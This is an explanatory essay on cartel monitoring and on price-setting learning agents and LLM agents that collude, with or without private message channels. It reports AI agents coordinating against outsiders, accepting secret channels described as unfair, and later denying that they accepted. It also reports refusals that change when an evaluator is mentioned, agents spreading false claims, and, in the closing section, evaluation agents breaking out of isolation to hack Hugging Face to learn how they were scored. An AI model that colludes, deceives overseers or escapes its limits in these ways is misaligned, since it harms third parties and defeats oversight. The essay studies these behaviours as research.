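*Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) draws on European Commission decisions to describe how several cartels monitored their own members. In the early 1990s, five producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, agreed on sales quotas. Each company sent its monthly sales figures to a manager at Ajinomoto, one of the five, who prepared a spreadsheet for the cartel's quarterly meetings. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from those that had sold less than theirs. The citric acid cartel had a similar system and paid Swiss auditors to check the figures.

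Some members lied. Ajinomoto itself hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, about 5 per cent of its 1992 quota. Harrington and Skrzypacz still consider the lysine agreement largely successful.

Their model explains why such reports can be honest even though they cost the sender money. Each seller pays a fixed amount z for every unit it reports, and the others share the payment. With two sellers and z = 3, taking a sale from the rival costs 6, because the seller pays 3 instead of receiving 3. Each seller then sets its price as if its unit cost were 6 higher, so it wants to charge the agreed price rather than undercut it. But the payment also tempts it to report too few sales.

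The cartel counters that temptation by making its own collapse more likely the lower the total reported sales. A seller that hides a unit saves z but risks losing its future collusive profits. Reporting too many sales is also risky because the total might exceed the largest possible demand.

This works only if demand isn't too volatile, because honest reports in a weak month can also end the cartel. If competitive sellers would add a fixed margin to their costs and every level of demand between a minimum and a maximum is equally likely, the maximum must be less than n/(n − 2) times the minimum for n sellers. The ratio must therefore be below 3 for three sellers and below about 1.67 for five. Only unexpected variation counts, and Harrington and Skrzypacz think this is usually small in the commodity markets where cartels are common. The model also assumes that total demand doesn't depend on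 price.

Both models use reports to deter undercutting, but the lysine scheme also needs a way to move money between the sellers. In practice, the cartels moved it by buying from one another, which was common in these markets and so raised little suspicion.

### Cartels that keep data from one another

Other cartels hid each member's figures from the rest. At Italian meetings of the cartel in isostatic graphite, an industrial material, members passed round a calculator and each secretly added its own sales, so that everyone saw only the total. The copper plumbing tube cartel at first kept a spreadsheet of each producer's deliveries, but from 1998 it used a statistical bureau that returned only totals. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2017), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, argue that such secrecy can help a cartel.

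Their main model has several markets. Each seller has a cost advantage in its home market, and the cartel agrees that each will sell only there. A seller always notices when someone enters its market, so it doesn't need reports to catch a cheat. But a potential cheat could use detailed reports to work out how to price in the markets it wants to enter.

In a simplified version of an example from Sugaya and Wolitzky, sharing data makes cheating more tempting without making it easier to detect. A customer in the rival's home market buys one unit, and the rival's price is 4 or 6 with equal probability. An invader with a cost of 1 that doesn't know the price should charge just under 4, which always wins the sale and earns about 3. Charging just under 6 wins only half the time and earns about 2.5 on average. If the invader knows the price, it can undercut it each time and earn about 3 or 5, for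 an average of 4. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove, under assumptions about costs and demand, that more precise information never reduces how patient firms must be to stay out of each other's markets, and they give an example where it increases it.

Privacy can help even if costs and demand never change. In another of their examples, a home seller faces one possible entrant. If the entrant stays out, the home seller earns 4 from a high price and 3 from a low one. The entrant gains 3 by entering against a high price, loses 3 by entering against a low price, and earns 0 if it stays out. The discount factor is only 0.21. If both see all past actions, the entrant comes in every period and joint profit is 3. The home seller would charge the low price now only if it had at least a 70 per cent chance of charging the high price unopposed in the next period, but an entrant that anticipated this would stay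 out only if that chance were at most 63 per cent.

A mediator can solve this by tossing a coin once and telling only the home seller whether to charge the low price in odd or in even periods. The entrant then considers both prices equally likely in every period, so it would earn nothing on average by entering and stays out. Joint profit rises to 3.5.

Sugaya and Wolitzky also show conditions under which full transparency is best for a cartel, and standard models of price or quantity competition with linear demand meet them. In those markets, the best collusive plan is predictable even without data about the past, so the data help firms detect cheating without giving a cheat anything to exploit. The effect of a message therefore depends on whether it mainly helps the victim recognise cheating or helps the cheat choose when to do it.

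### What a rule would have to stop

A ban on discussing future prices or plans leaves all these mechanisms intact, because the messages concern past sales. The messages that matter differ from one mechanism to another:

| Mechanism | What the agents exchange | What would disrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching reports | Each seller's latest sales, reported simultaneously | Blocking sales reports, or letting one seller read the other's before it writes |
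| Quotas with compensation | Each seller's sales, and payments | Blocking the reports or the payments |
| Separate home markets | At most totals | Little to block, and more detailed data can weaken it |
| Punishing visible price cuts | Nothing | No restriction on messages |

The first row depends on timing because a cheater that sees its rival's report before sending its own can copy it. The citric acid cartel did not fully guard against this. According to Harrington and Skrzypacz, Hoffmann-La Roche collected the other members' figures before adding its own.

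Letting sellers share only totals restricts collusion less than it seems to. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *Information exchange in cartels*, describe the legal reasoning that colluders will struggle if they cannot identify who cut the price. But when there are only two sellers, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. The matching rule also works without identifying the cheater. In Harrington and Skrzypacz's scheme, the decision to end the cartel depends only on the total, although the payments require individual figures.

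Making the reports public wouldn't stop the matching rule from working either, since the rule needs no secrecy once both sellers have written their reports. Publication would help only an outsider who recognised that routine sales figures were keeping the price high. *Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* warns that antitrust authorities may need to watch even unverifiable messages, and that warning applies here.

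All these theorems concern equilibria, and they don't establish whether learning agents would reach them. The agents would have to learn to report honestly, compare the reports and punish a mismatch, and none of these habits raises an agent's profit until the others are in place. The standard Q-learner's table records only last period's prices, so it can't react to a sales report unless its designer adds one to the state. People don't always find such equilibria either. In the experiments of *Collusion with secret price cuts*, players who couldn't perfectly observe their rivals' prices colluded less than those who could, and they seemed to settle on the competitive outcome of the one-shot game instead of using punishment strategies.

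## How far agents collude with no message channel

If learning programs that see each other's prices already earn most of the monopoly profit without messages, closing their message channel can't achieve much.

Most of the experiments use the same market. Each unit costs $1 to make, and each customer buys from seller 1, from seller 2 or from nobody. At prices p₁ and p₂, seller 1's share of the customers is

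$$q_1=\frac{e^{4(2-p_1)}}{e^{4(2-p_1)}+e^{4(2-p_2)}+1}.$$

At the competitive (Nash) price of about $1.47, each seller earns 0.22 per potential customer. At the monopoly price of about $1.92, each earns 0.34. The difference is the monopoly gain, the most that collusion could add to each seller's profit.

### Two Q-learners

Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello ran the best-known simulation of this market in 2020. Two Q-learners set prices knowing only the previous period's prices, and they were not designed to cooperate. Nisan and Zerah (2026) report in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* that the learners typically captured about 70 per cent of the monopoly gain, which is what both sellers would earn by always charging about $1.70. After a price cut, the learners charged low prices for several periods and then gradually returned to high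 ones. The four economists interpreted this as punishment.

A program that lowers its price after a rival's cut may not be punishing the rival. Dorner points out that undercutting is often the self-interested reply, and that only a response that reduces the punisher's own profit is strong evidence of tacit collusion. In this market, the most profitable one-period reply to a rival's price of $1.60 is about $1.53, so a program that responds with $1.53 gives up no profit in that period.

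High prices can also come and go without punishment. In the model in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024), independent random shocks occasionally push two sellers' prices up together. Each seller then infers that its rival matches its price changes one for one, which makes a higher price look safe. Both raise prices further and soon get close to the monopoly level. The correlation between their prices then disappears, and they begin undercutting each other. Someone who saw only the prices could mistake the undercutting for a cartel punishing a member that cheated.

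Q-learning is also slow. Cao and Hu (2026) report in *LLM Collusion* that it needs hundreds of thousands to millions of periods of training. A million periods would take almost two years at one price change a minute, and over 2,700 years at one a day. Cao and Hu also report an objection by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel that firms would first have to coordinate implicitly on which algorithm to use. Fish and colleagues add that competitors can easily exploit Q-learning programs.

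Cao and Hu cite some evidence from a real market. A study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues found that margins rose by 28 per cent when both stations in a local duopoly adopted algorithmic pricing. The margins alone do not show how the programs arrived at the higher prices.

### Two language models

Language models don't need the long training. Fish and colleagues had two of them set prices in a market like the one above. They gave each agent all past prices and its own sales, but didn't tell it the demand formula or that its rival was a program. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, within 100 periods for GPT-4. The result also held with noisy demand, two different algorithms, and the newer GPT-5.2.

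The wording of the instructions made a large difference. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Agents charged supracompetitive prices under both versions, but those given the first earned profits close to the monopoly level and wrote more about avoiding price wars.

To test whether this reasoning affected the prices, Fish and colleagues rewound a session and replaced the agent's latest reasoning with a passage from another session that advised against price wars. The agent then set a substantially higher price. This is unusually direct evidence of a cause, because researchers cannot swap a human manager's reasoning. The evidence that the agents punished low prices is weaker, because it comes from a regression in which they answered a low price with low prices for several periods, and selfish replies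 could also explain that pattern.

Other tests have produced mixed results. Keystone, an economics consultancy, ran GPT-4o and o3-mini eight times each in a similar market, with 3,000 periods per run, and prices settled at the competitive level. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) tested nine models with a score that is positive when prices are above the competitive level and negative when they are below it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged +0.98 and GPT-5 +0.56, while all the open-source models averaged below zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +0.72 under one prompt and +0.02 under another. The more capable models seem more prone to tacit collusion, but the ranking is uncertain because each model had six to ten runs and the prompt's wording strongly affected the scores.

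### When the sellers differ

Real competitors are unlikely to run identical agents with identical goals. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested one difference between agents at a time, using a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. The prompt told a patient agent to use a discount factor of 0.95 and a myopic agent to use 0. Each row below averages ten runs. The last column is calculated from the demand formula, assuming both sellers charge the average price.

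| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Share of the monopoly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | 22% | 91% |
| Both patient, one with a 14-billion-parameter model | $1.78 | 21% | 87% |
| One patient, one myopic | $1.62 | 10% | 49% |
| Only one sees the rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% | 36% |
| Both myopic | $1.47 | about 0% | 0% |

The patient pair passes one of Dorner's other tests for collusion because neither agent makes a price cut that would obviously raise its short-term profit. When its rival charges $1.80, an agent could earn 11 per cent more in that period by cutting its own price from $1.80 to about $1.61, the most profitable one-period price.

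Differences in patience matter because collusion requires both sellers to avoid undercutting. In one typical run, the patient agent charged $1.65 and the myopic one $1.60. The best one-period reply to $1.65 is about $1.55, so even the myopic agent undercut by less than would have maximized its one-period profit.

Unequal data matter because a seller can punish only what it notices. Keppo and colleagues work this out for the case where a rival detects a price cut with some probability m. For the two sellers with profits of 15, 10, 5 and 0, their condition becomes

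$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1+m}.$$

The minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion is the standard 0.5 when the rival always notices a price cut, and 2/3 when it notices half of all cuts. If the rival never notices, no discount factor below 1 is enough.

Agents of different model sizes settled on nearly the same price as agents of equal size, but they took 458 periods to do so instead of 195. The larger model led and the smaller one followed, so unequal ability may have helped them coordinate by giving each a role.

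The number of sellers also affected prices. Three patient agents averaged $2.00, which is the full monopoly price for three products. Four averaged $1.63, and five had not converged after 1,000 periods, when their lowest price averaged $1.51. Keppo and colleagues report these as increases of 36, 11 and 3 per cent over $1.47, but that is the competitive price for two sellers. With the same demand settings, the competitive price falls to about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five, so the increases are closer to 46, 23 and 15 per cent.

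When a patient language model faced a Q-learner, prices stayed 2 to 8 per cent above $1.47 and did not converge within the 1,000 periods of the run. Keppo and colleagues conclude that different kinds of algorithm cannot read each other's signals. That may be right, but 1,000 periods is a very short time for a Q-learner that is still learning.

The fragility also depends on the model. With GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, two patient agents raised the price by 57 per cent, and two agents with unequal data still raised it by 42 per cent. A 57 per cent increase puts the price at about $2.31, well above the monopoly price. So many customers would stop buying at that price that each seller would earn only about 8 per cent more than under competition, a gain far smaller than the harm to customers.

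### An instruction not to collude

Keppo and colleagues also told the GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion. Most pairs then charged between $1.03 and $1.05, barely above their cost of $1. The pair with unequal data charged $1.44, 2 per cent below the competitive price.

Most agents therefore cut their prices too far, below the competitive level of $1.47. At $1.04 a seller earns about a tenth of its competitive profit, so few firms would keep the instruction voluntarily. A better-worded instruction might bring prices closer to the competitive level. The test does show that the market did not make GPT-5-mini's high prices unavoidable, since changing the prompt removed them without changing what the agents could see or send.

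### Two sellers with one model

Two sellers that use the same language model have a shared model, though not necessarily a common prior. Cao and Hu describe how this could raise prices even if neither seller's agent reacts to the other. Their model has two prices and one parameter r between 1 and 2, which measures how profitable high prices are. With r = 1.5, the profits are:

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
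|---|---|---|
| Own price high | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| Own price low | 3.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

Each seller, acting alone, always earns 0.5 more by charging the low price, but both follow the recommendations of one language model. In each period the model is in a hidden "high" mode with probability θ, its propensity, and otherwise in a "low" mode. It recommends a price to each seller separately, and each recommendation matches the mode with probability ρ, which Cao and Hu call output fidelity. A provider can raise ρ by setting the model to give reproducible answers.

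The provider periodically retrains the model on both sellers' results. θ goes up if sellers that received "high" earned more on average than those that received "low", and goes down otherwise.

Take θ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.85. The two recommendations match with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. The average profits are then

$$\text{high: } 3(0.745)+1.5(0.255)\approx 2.62,\qquad \text{low: } 2(0.745)+3.5(0.255)\approx 2.38.$$

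The high price looks better by 0.24 on average, although either seller could gain 0.5 by ignoring a "high" recommendation. The averages are misleading because when one seller is told "high", its rival usually is too. Retraining in effect treats the sellers as near-copies that make matching choices, which favours the high price.

At θ = 0.5, the high price looks better whenever the recommendations match more than a share 1/r of the time. This gives the critical fidelity

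$$\rho_c=\frac{1+\sqrt{(2-r)/r}}{2},$$

which is about 0.789 for r = 1.5. Below it, θ always falls to zero and the market becomes competitive. Above it, the outcome depends on where θ starts. At ρ = 0.85, a model that starts below 0.154 ends up recommending low prices, because a rare "high" usually meets a "low". A model that starts above 0.154 moves to 0.846, where both sellers charge the high price in about 61 per cent of periods. The occasional low prices make the pattern harder to recognise as collusion. With perfect fidelity, θ rises to 1 from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1.

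When the provider retrains often, each batch of data is small and noisy, and the noise can push θ across the dividing line. Cao and Hu simulated 20 runs for each batch size at ρ = 0.85, starting from θ = 0.5. The share that ended in collusion rose from 15 per cent with retraining after every period to 70 per cent after every 4, 95 per cent after every 16 and 100 per cent after every 64. Providers usually release major updates every 6 to 12 months, which corresponds to very large batches. Large batches can also benefit customers, because they make competition more certain when the model starts below the dividing line.

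Cao and Hu argue that real models probably start above the line, partly because business texts describe the benefits of coordinated pricing. They cite experiments by Robinson and Burden in which language models cooperated about 98 per cent of the time when a game was framed as real business and 37 per cent when it was framed as imaginary. The low prices that open-source models set in *Faithful yet Collusive* suggest that starting points vary widely.

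The argument depends on both sellers facing the same hidden mode in the same period. Separate queries to a language model share its weights but not normally its random draws. If each query drew its own mode, the rival's price would be unrelated to the seller's own recommendation, and the low price would look better by 0.5 at every θ. Something common to both queries, such as the same market news, would have to set the mode. Cao and Hu's model also assumes two sellers, queries without price history, and a provider that learns how profitable its recommendations were, and they do not test it on actual language models.

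A June revision, retitled *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (2026), stresses that anything that loosens the link between the shared propensity and actual prices favours competition, including the use of several AI providers and sellers sometimes ignoring the recommendations. If both sellers replaced a recommendation with a coin toss in more than about 18 per cent of periods, effective fidelity would fall from 0.85 to below 0.789. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* concludes that when firms predict what each customer will pay, consumers are worse off the more correlated those predictions are. Firms may even accept less accurate predictions in order to coordinate.

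### Learners that end up competing

Some learning rules prevent high prices in the long run. Nisan and Zerah call an agent domination-avoiding if it almost never plays an action that a single other action would have beaten in nearly every past period. They prove that two such agents, choosing from a finite list of prices in the market above, almost always end up within two price steps of the competitive price.

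The proof rules out prices in rounds. Suppose no price on the list is above the monopoly price of $1.92. The best reply to $1.92 is about $1.66, and charging more than $1.66 earns less than charging $1.66 whatever the rival does, so both agents stop using higher prices. Once neither goes above $1.66, the same argument rules out prices above $1.55, then $1.51, then $1.49, and so on down to about $1.47. Similar steps rule out prices that are too low, so only prices near $1.47 are left.

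Low regret alone does not guarantee competitive prices. Nisan and Zerah also prove that, in a version of the market where customers cannot refuse to buy, two agents can each have vanishing regret and still reach arbitrarily high prices. Regret compares an agent's profit only with what one fixed price would have earned over the whole history, and a pair whose prices rise and fall together can pass that test. The theorem shows that such agents exist, but not that common ones behave this way. Exponential weights, for example, avoids dominated actions and went to the competitive price in the simulations. All rules that leave no regret about swapping one action for another also avoid dominated actions.

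An agent with memory is still domination-avoiding if it runs a separate domination-avoiding rule for each of finitely many situations, such as each pair of past prices. A message received before the agent sets its price could be another such situation, which suggests that an open channel would not by itself lead these agents to collude.

The theorem does not apply to Q-learners because they take future profit into account. They can learn that a price cut raises profit now but leads to a less profitable state, and therefore avoid it. A language model told to maximise long-run profit can presumably do the same. Keppo and colleagues' myopic pairs, by contrast, reached the competitive price, as domination-avoiding agents would. The theorem also requires both sellers to belong to the class, so it does not rule out the high prices in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, where only one seller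 did.

### What closing the channel leaves in place

A message ban can remove only the collusion that messages add. In Keppo and colleagues' main experiment, the matched patient agents captured 91 per cent of the monopoly gain without messages, so messages could have added at most another 9 per cent. The pair with unequal data captured 36 per cent, so messages could have added far more, especially if the better-informed seller could pass on the missing prices. A ban should therefore reduce collusion more between dissimilar agents.

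When sellers can see each other's prices, they can use them in place of some messages. A seller can propose a higher price by charging it, and its rival can accept by raising its own price too. A regulator could stop this only by hiding the prices from the sellers, which is difficult when customers need to see them.

Sellers that share a model need not send each other anything to collude. In Cao and Hu's account, the provider receives each seller's prices and profits, and this information changes the propensity of the model both sellers use. A rule against messages between the sellers' agents would not stop this feedback. Stopping it would require limiting what the provider may learn from competing clients, or having the sellers use different models.

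## What happens when language-model agents are given a channel

Researchers have to run the same agents with and without a channel to find out what it adds to collusion. Experiments with auctions, card games and office tasks, unlike the cheap-talk games, include outsiders who can lose when the agents cooperate.

### More coordination, less profit

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had ten language-model agents, five sellers and five buyers, trade an unspecified metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round. When a bid was at least as high as an ask, a trade took place at the midpoint of the two. In ten sessions, each seller could also send one message per round, which the other sellers read before the next round and the buyers never saw. In another ten, the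 sellers had no channel.

| | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average trade price | $90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | $87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) |
| Sellers' total profit | $450.60 (380.92 to 521.33) | $612.82 (385.01 to 919.44) |

The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals. A second language model read each seller's private reasoning, but not its messages, and graded it from 1 (no coordination) to 4. The grades were significantly higher when the sellers could write to each other, so they were clearly trying harder to coordinate. With the channel, their asks also stayed above $90, the study's benchmark for the competitive price, and moved closer together over time. Without it, asks were no longer above $90 after the first ten rounds.

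The sellers nevertheless earned less, apparently because they sold less. At $90.52 a seller makes $10.52 per lot, so their total profit of $450.60 corresponds to about 43 sales, compared with about 79 without messages. Both figures are rough because the average price does not weight rounds by the number of trades. The market had room for 150 trades, which at $90 each would have earned the sellers $1,500. The buyers had also been told to maximise profit, and they held out for low prices while the sellers held out for high ones. Each missed trade lost $20 that the two sides could have shared. On the same rough figures, the buyers' total gain fell from about $980 to $410.

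If collusion has to raise the colluders' joint payoff, these sellers tried to collude but failed. They might have done better with more time, because the sellers with a channel profited from more of their high asks towards the end of the session.

The price difference is uncertain too. The two intervals overlap, and if the errors are roughly normal, the interval for the $2.81 difference runs from about −$0.20 to $5.80. The $90 benchmark is also partly a convention. With five buyers at $100 and five sellers at $80, supply equals demand at any price in between, and $90 is the price that splits the gain evenly.

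Both sides used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. In further sessions where some buyers were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 sellers with the same channel earned $602.57, which is $152 more than before. That difference is almost as large as the one between having a channel and not having one, so how the buyers bargain may matter as much as whether the sellers can talk. Both models are now well over a year old, and newer ones might bargain better on either side.

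### Plans that stay on paper

A judge that reads only what agents write can overstate how much they collude. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a smaller auction with three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. The agents had an optional chat and could send private messages to anyone who accepted them. The instructions explained how to send messages but did not suggest what to use them for. With every model tested, sellers proposed minimum asks, and some took turns getting the highest bid. OpenAI's o3 model read the logs and scored each game from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4.

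The post reports no runs without the chat and no comparison of prices, so it shows what the agents wrote but not what effect their messages had. Its one variation blocked messages between traders on the same side of the market. The judge still found cases of collusion, such as a seller and a buyer who repeatedly agreed on an ask of 40 and a bid of 64, which gave a trade at 52. Buyers and sellers normally agree on prices, although a private agreement may shut out the other traders. In the double auction, the sellers' messages were just as explicit but did not raise their profits.

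Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, measured words and actions separately. Their agents work as a team on problems such as dividing software tasks among engineers or scheduling patients in hospitals. Each problem has a formula F for the team's total reward, so it is possible to calculate how far the actual choices x fell short of the best ones, x*:

$$\text{regret} \;=\; F(x^{*})-F(x).$$

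Regret measures the team's loss, so it misses cases where two agents take the best tasks for themselves without lowering the team's total. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also calculate each agent's own regret, the most it could have gained by changing only its own choice. The coalition advantage is the average individual regret among the outsiders minus the average within the coalition. If two coalition members could each have gained 1 point and every outsider 3 points, the advantage is 2.

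To test for unprompted collusion, researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel in addition to the public one. The instructions stayed the same and did not hint at collusion. Across 19 models with ten runs each, the private channel raised the score given by a language-model judge by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 5 (interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition advantage rose by 0.31 (interval −0.52 to 1.19), so the channel had no detectable effect on actions. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, but about half would show an increase even if the channel had no effect.

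Even the rise in the judge's score may exaggerate the collusion. One of the three scoring guides lists secrecy as a sign of strong collusion, and any conversation on a private channel is secret from the rest of the team. In a sample message that the paper labels as unprompted collusion, one agent claims a poster task, suggests that its partner take another and says they should avoid duplicates. An agent trying to help the whole team might have written the same message. When three people rated 36 transcripts, the judge's ranking agreed fairly well with theirs under the simplest guide (a correlation of 0.67) and less well under the other two (about 0.4).

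GPT-4.1-mini is a possible exception. In 50 runs, the private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. Nakamura and colleagues picked this model because it showed a large effect in the first ten runs, and they call the result exploratory. They also note that a private channel gives two agents both secrecy and more room to communicate, and that their test cannot separate the effects of the two.

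A one-sentence instruction to maximise the coalition's joint reward had a much larger effect. The coalition advantage then rose in 15 of the 19 models, and the judge's score rose by at least one point in 15. But some agents planned to collude and then chose actions that did not help them, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". They tested with Kimi-K2 whether this happened because other agents had already taken the good tasks. Letting the colluders choose first barely helped, even though better choices were open to them.

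### Where the colluders sit

The layout of the public network also matters. Nakamura and colleagues found the least unprompted collusion on the private channel when the public network let every agent write to every other agent. In a meeting-scheduling task, they had some agents spread false claims about when others were free. If each liar picked a different victim, then in networks where everyone was at most two steps apart the claims often convinced few agents, because honest agents could check with a neighbour. If all the liars told the same lie about one victim, in most layouts belief in it grew roughly in proportion to the number of liars. The quality of the final schedule changed less than the agents' beliefs did.

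Colluders in the software task also tried to persuade the rest of the team to make worse choices. Claiming authority over the others helped GPT-4.1-mini colluders when all messages passed through a central agent, cutting their average regret from 6.6 to 3.2, but hurt them in a randomly connected network, raising it from 4.3 to 6.7. Each average covers only five runs. The failures often occurred because two colluders chose the same attractive task and were penalized for the duplication, which they could have prevented by using their private channel better.

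In the hospital task, one agent controls supplies that every department needs. Coalitions that included this agent usually achieved their assigned goal, whether that was a quiet advantage or open sabotage. Coalitions of ordinary departments often failed, although they had the same private channel. Colluders need the means to carry out a plan as well as a channel for agreeing on one.

### What colluders write and what it earns them

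In *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents a private channel in two games. One was Liar's Bar, in which four players take turns laying cards face down and claiming that they match a target card. The next player may challenge the claim, and whoever is wrong risks elimination. Two small models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, received the channel in game 20 of 50, and the researchers repeated the sequence three times.

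The allies sent 1,869 messages in 31 games. They revealed their own cards in 79.6 per cent of the messages, chose a player to target in 73.6 per cent, and promised not to challenge each other in 73.7 per cent. They often shared private facts and agreed on actions in the same message. Their play changed to match. They challenged 97.6 per cent of the time before the channel opened and 30.7 per cent afterwards, while bluffing only slightly more often.

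| Average score per game | Before the channel | After | Same split, no channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar: allies | 10.33 | 31.80 | 8.36 → 8.65 |
| Liar's Bar: outsiders | 2.99 | 3.06 | 3.90 → 3.89 |
| Cleanup: allies | 6.79 | 5.87 | 6.33 → 5.96 |
| Cleanup: outsiders | 5.54 | 0.32 | 5.33 → 5.84 |

In Cleanup, a shared-resource game, apples grow only while somebody keeps a river clean, and players can briefly freeze one another. Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B were the pair with the channel, which opened in game 5 of 20.

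Zeng and Rudzicz adopt Foxabbott and colleagues' definition of collusion, which requires that the allies gain and the outsiders lose. Neither game clearly shows both. In Liar's Bar, the allies tripled their score, but the outsiders scored about the same after the channel opened (3.06) as before (2.99). Zeng and Rudzicz compare the 3.06 with the 3.89 that outsiders scored in runs without a channel, but these outsiders were already behind before the channel opened. In Cleanup, the outsiders lost almost everything, but the allies gained nothing on average. The offer in Cleanup also included an "auto-success" addendum, which Zeng and Rudzicz say made the allies' plans take effect more reliably, so the messages alone may not explain the outsiders' losses.

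Liar's Bar is still the clearest case of agents benefiting from a channel. The allies had a much simpler task than the five sellers in the double auction, because they could promise not to challenge each other without having to agree on a price or find a buyer who would accept it.

### Accepting a channel described as unfair

In the same study, an agent could refuse the channel, which the offer described as secret and unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted had to name a partner, who could also refuse. Ten of the twelve models in the main test accepted every offer, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every one. A refusal also protected others, since an alliance needs two willing members. GPT-4.1 always accepted, but 70 per cent of the time it picked Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner and was turned down.

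Acceptance depended heavily on how the offer was worded. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same private channel in neutral terms, without calling it unfair or mentioning fighting the other players, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted every offer and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 58 per cent. When the offer instead raised ethical concerns, acceptance fell to 0 to 3 per cent among the eight larger models, but three of the four small models still accepted 62 to 95 per cent of offers.

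They later tested four newer models, with 50 offers of the channel for each combination of wording and observation. Some prompts added that an outside evaluator could inspect the decision:

| Share of offers accepted | Unfair, no evaluator mentioned | Neutral, no evaluator mentioned | Unfair, evaluator can inspect | Neutral, evaluator can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
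| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 82% |

When the offer called the channel unfair, three of the four newer models mostly or always refused it, while most of the older models did not. All four newer models accepted the neutral offer when the prompt did not mention an evaluator. Claude Sonnet 5 refused even when the prompt said the evaluator could not see its decision, so it may have been reacting to the mention of an evaluator rather than the chance of being caught. Claude Opus 5's 20 per cent is an average over five prompt versions with very different results.

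Asking the agents afterwards is not a reliable way to detect collusion. In follow-up tests on accepted offers, three of the four newer models sometimes denied having accepted. Nearly all of these denials came when the observer could see only the model's own report, not the record. Claude Sonnet 5 denied accepting in every case where the observer could see only its report. It usually denied accepting fair tools too, so its denials are not specific to collusion.

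### How far the instructions invited it

The prompts in these studies differ in how strongly they pushed the agents towards collusion. In the double auction, the instructions told sellers to maximize profit and did not suggest coordinating. Agrawal and colleagues still expected capable models to treat a private channel among competitors as a nudge to coordinate. An added message from a fictitious chief executive pushed much harder, telling sellers that management was tracking the average price of their completed trades and would decommission them if their margins were poor. The average price rose to $96.26, about $5.70 above the ordinary sessions with a channel and twice the difference the channel itself had made.

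That result is weak evidence about whether the sellers colluded. A seller judged on the average price of completed trades loses nothing by leaving goods unsold, so it has a reason to hold out for a high price whatever the other sellers do. Profit fell to $377.81, or roughly 23 sales. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the sellers may have been reluctant to lower their prices even if they weren't colluding.

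The agents in the LessWrong auction had instructions to maximise cumulative profit and to act solely as an "execution algorithm", with risk checks handled by another system. This removed one reason for restraint, since an agent could assume that the other system would stop anything improper. The post leaves open whether the agents would obey an explicit rule against coordinating prices.

Zeng and Rudzicz's baseline offer described the channel as provided by the game's designer, and the game is about deceiving the other players, so accepting it is weaker evidence of bad intentions than it would be in a real market. Leaving out the reference to the designer made no difference for most models, but GPT-4.1's acceptance fell to 52 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B's to zero. The instruction to maximise the score also mattered. Without it, GPT-4.1 refused 18 of 20 offers of a second unfair tool, a secret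 strategy hint, and mentioned fairness each time.

To test whether the models simply accept whatever a prompt offers, Zeng and Rudzicz offered them harmless tools in the same neutral wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B accepted these less often than the collusive tools, so simple compliance does not explain their behaviour. The other six larger models accepted every tool, harmless or collusive, so for them the test does not distinguish willingness to collude from a tendency to accept any offer.

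Of these studies, *COLOSSEUM* gave agents the least encouragement to collude. The agents had a shared goal, no rivals and no hint about what their private channel was for. On average across the models, the channel had no detectable effect on their actions. The studies use different tasks and models, so they can only be compared loosely, but the comparison suggests that a channel matters most when agents already have a reason to work against somebody.

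### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk investigated the incident for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and published their findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers.

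The messages therefore coordinated work towards a goal that the agents shared but the evaluation's designers had not set. The break-in harmed Hugging Face, and OpenAI could no longer trust its test. Nakamura and colleagues cite the incident as an example of agents colluding through a message board. It meets the definition's condition that others are harmed. It is less clear whether the agents also gained, since knowing how a scorer works helps only an agent that can use that knowledge.

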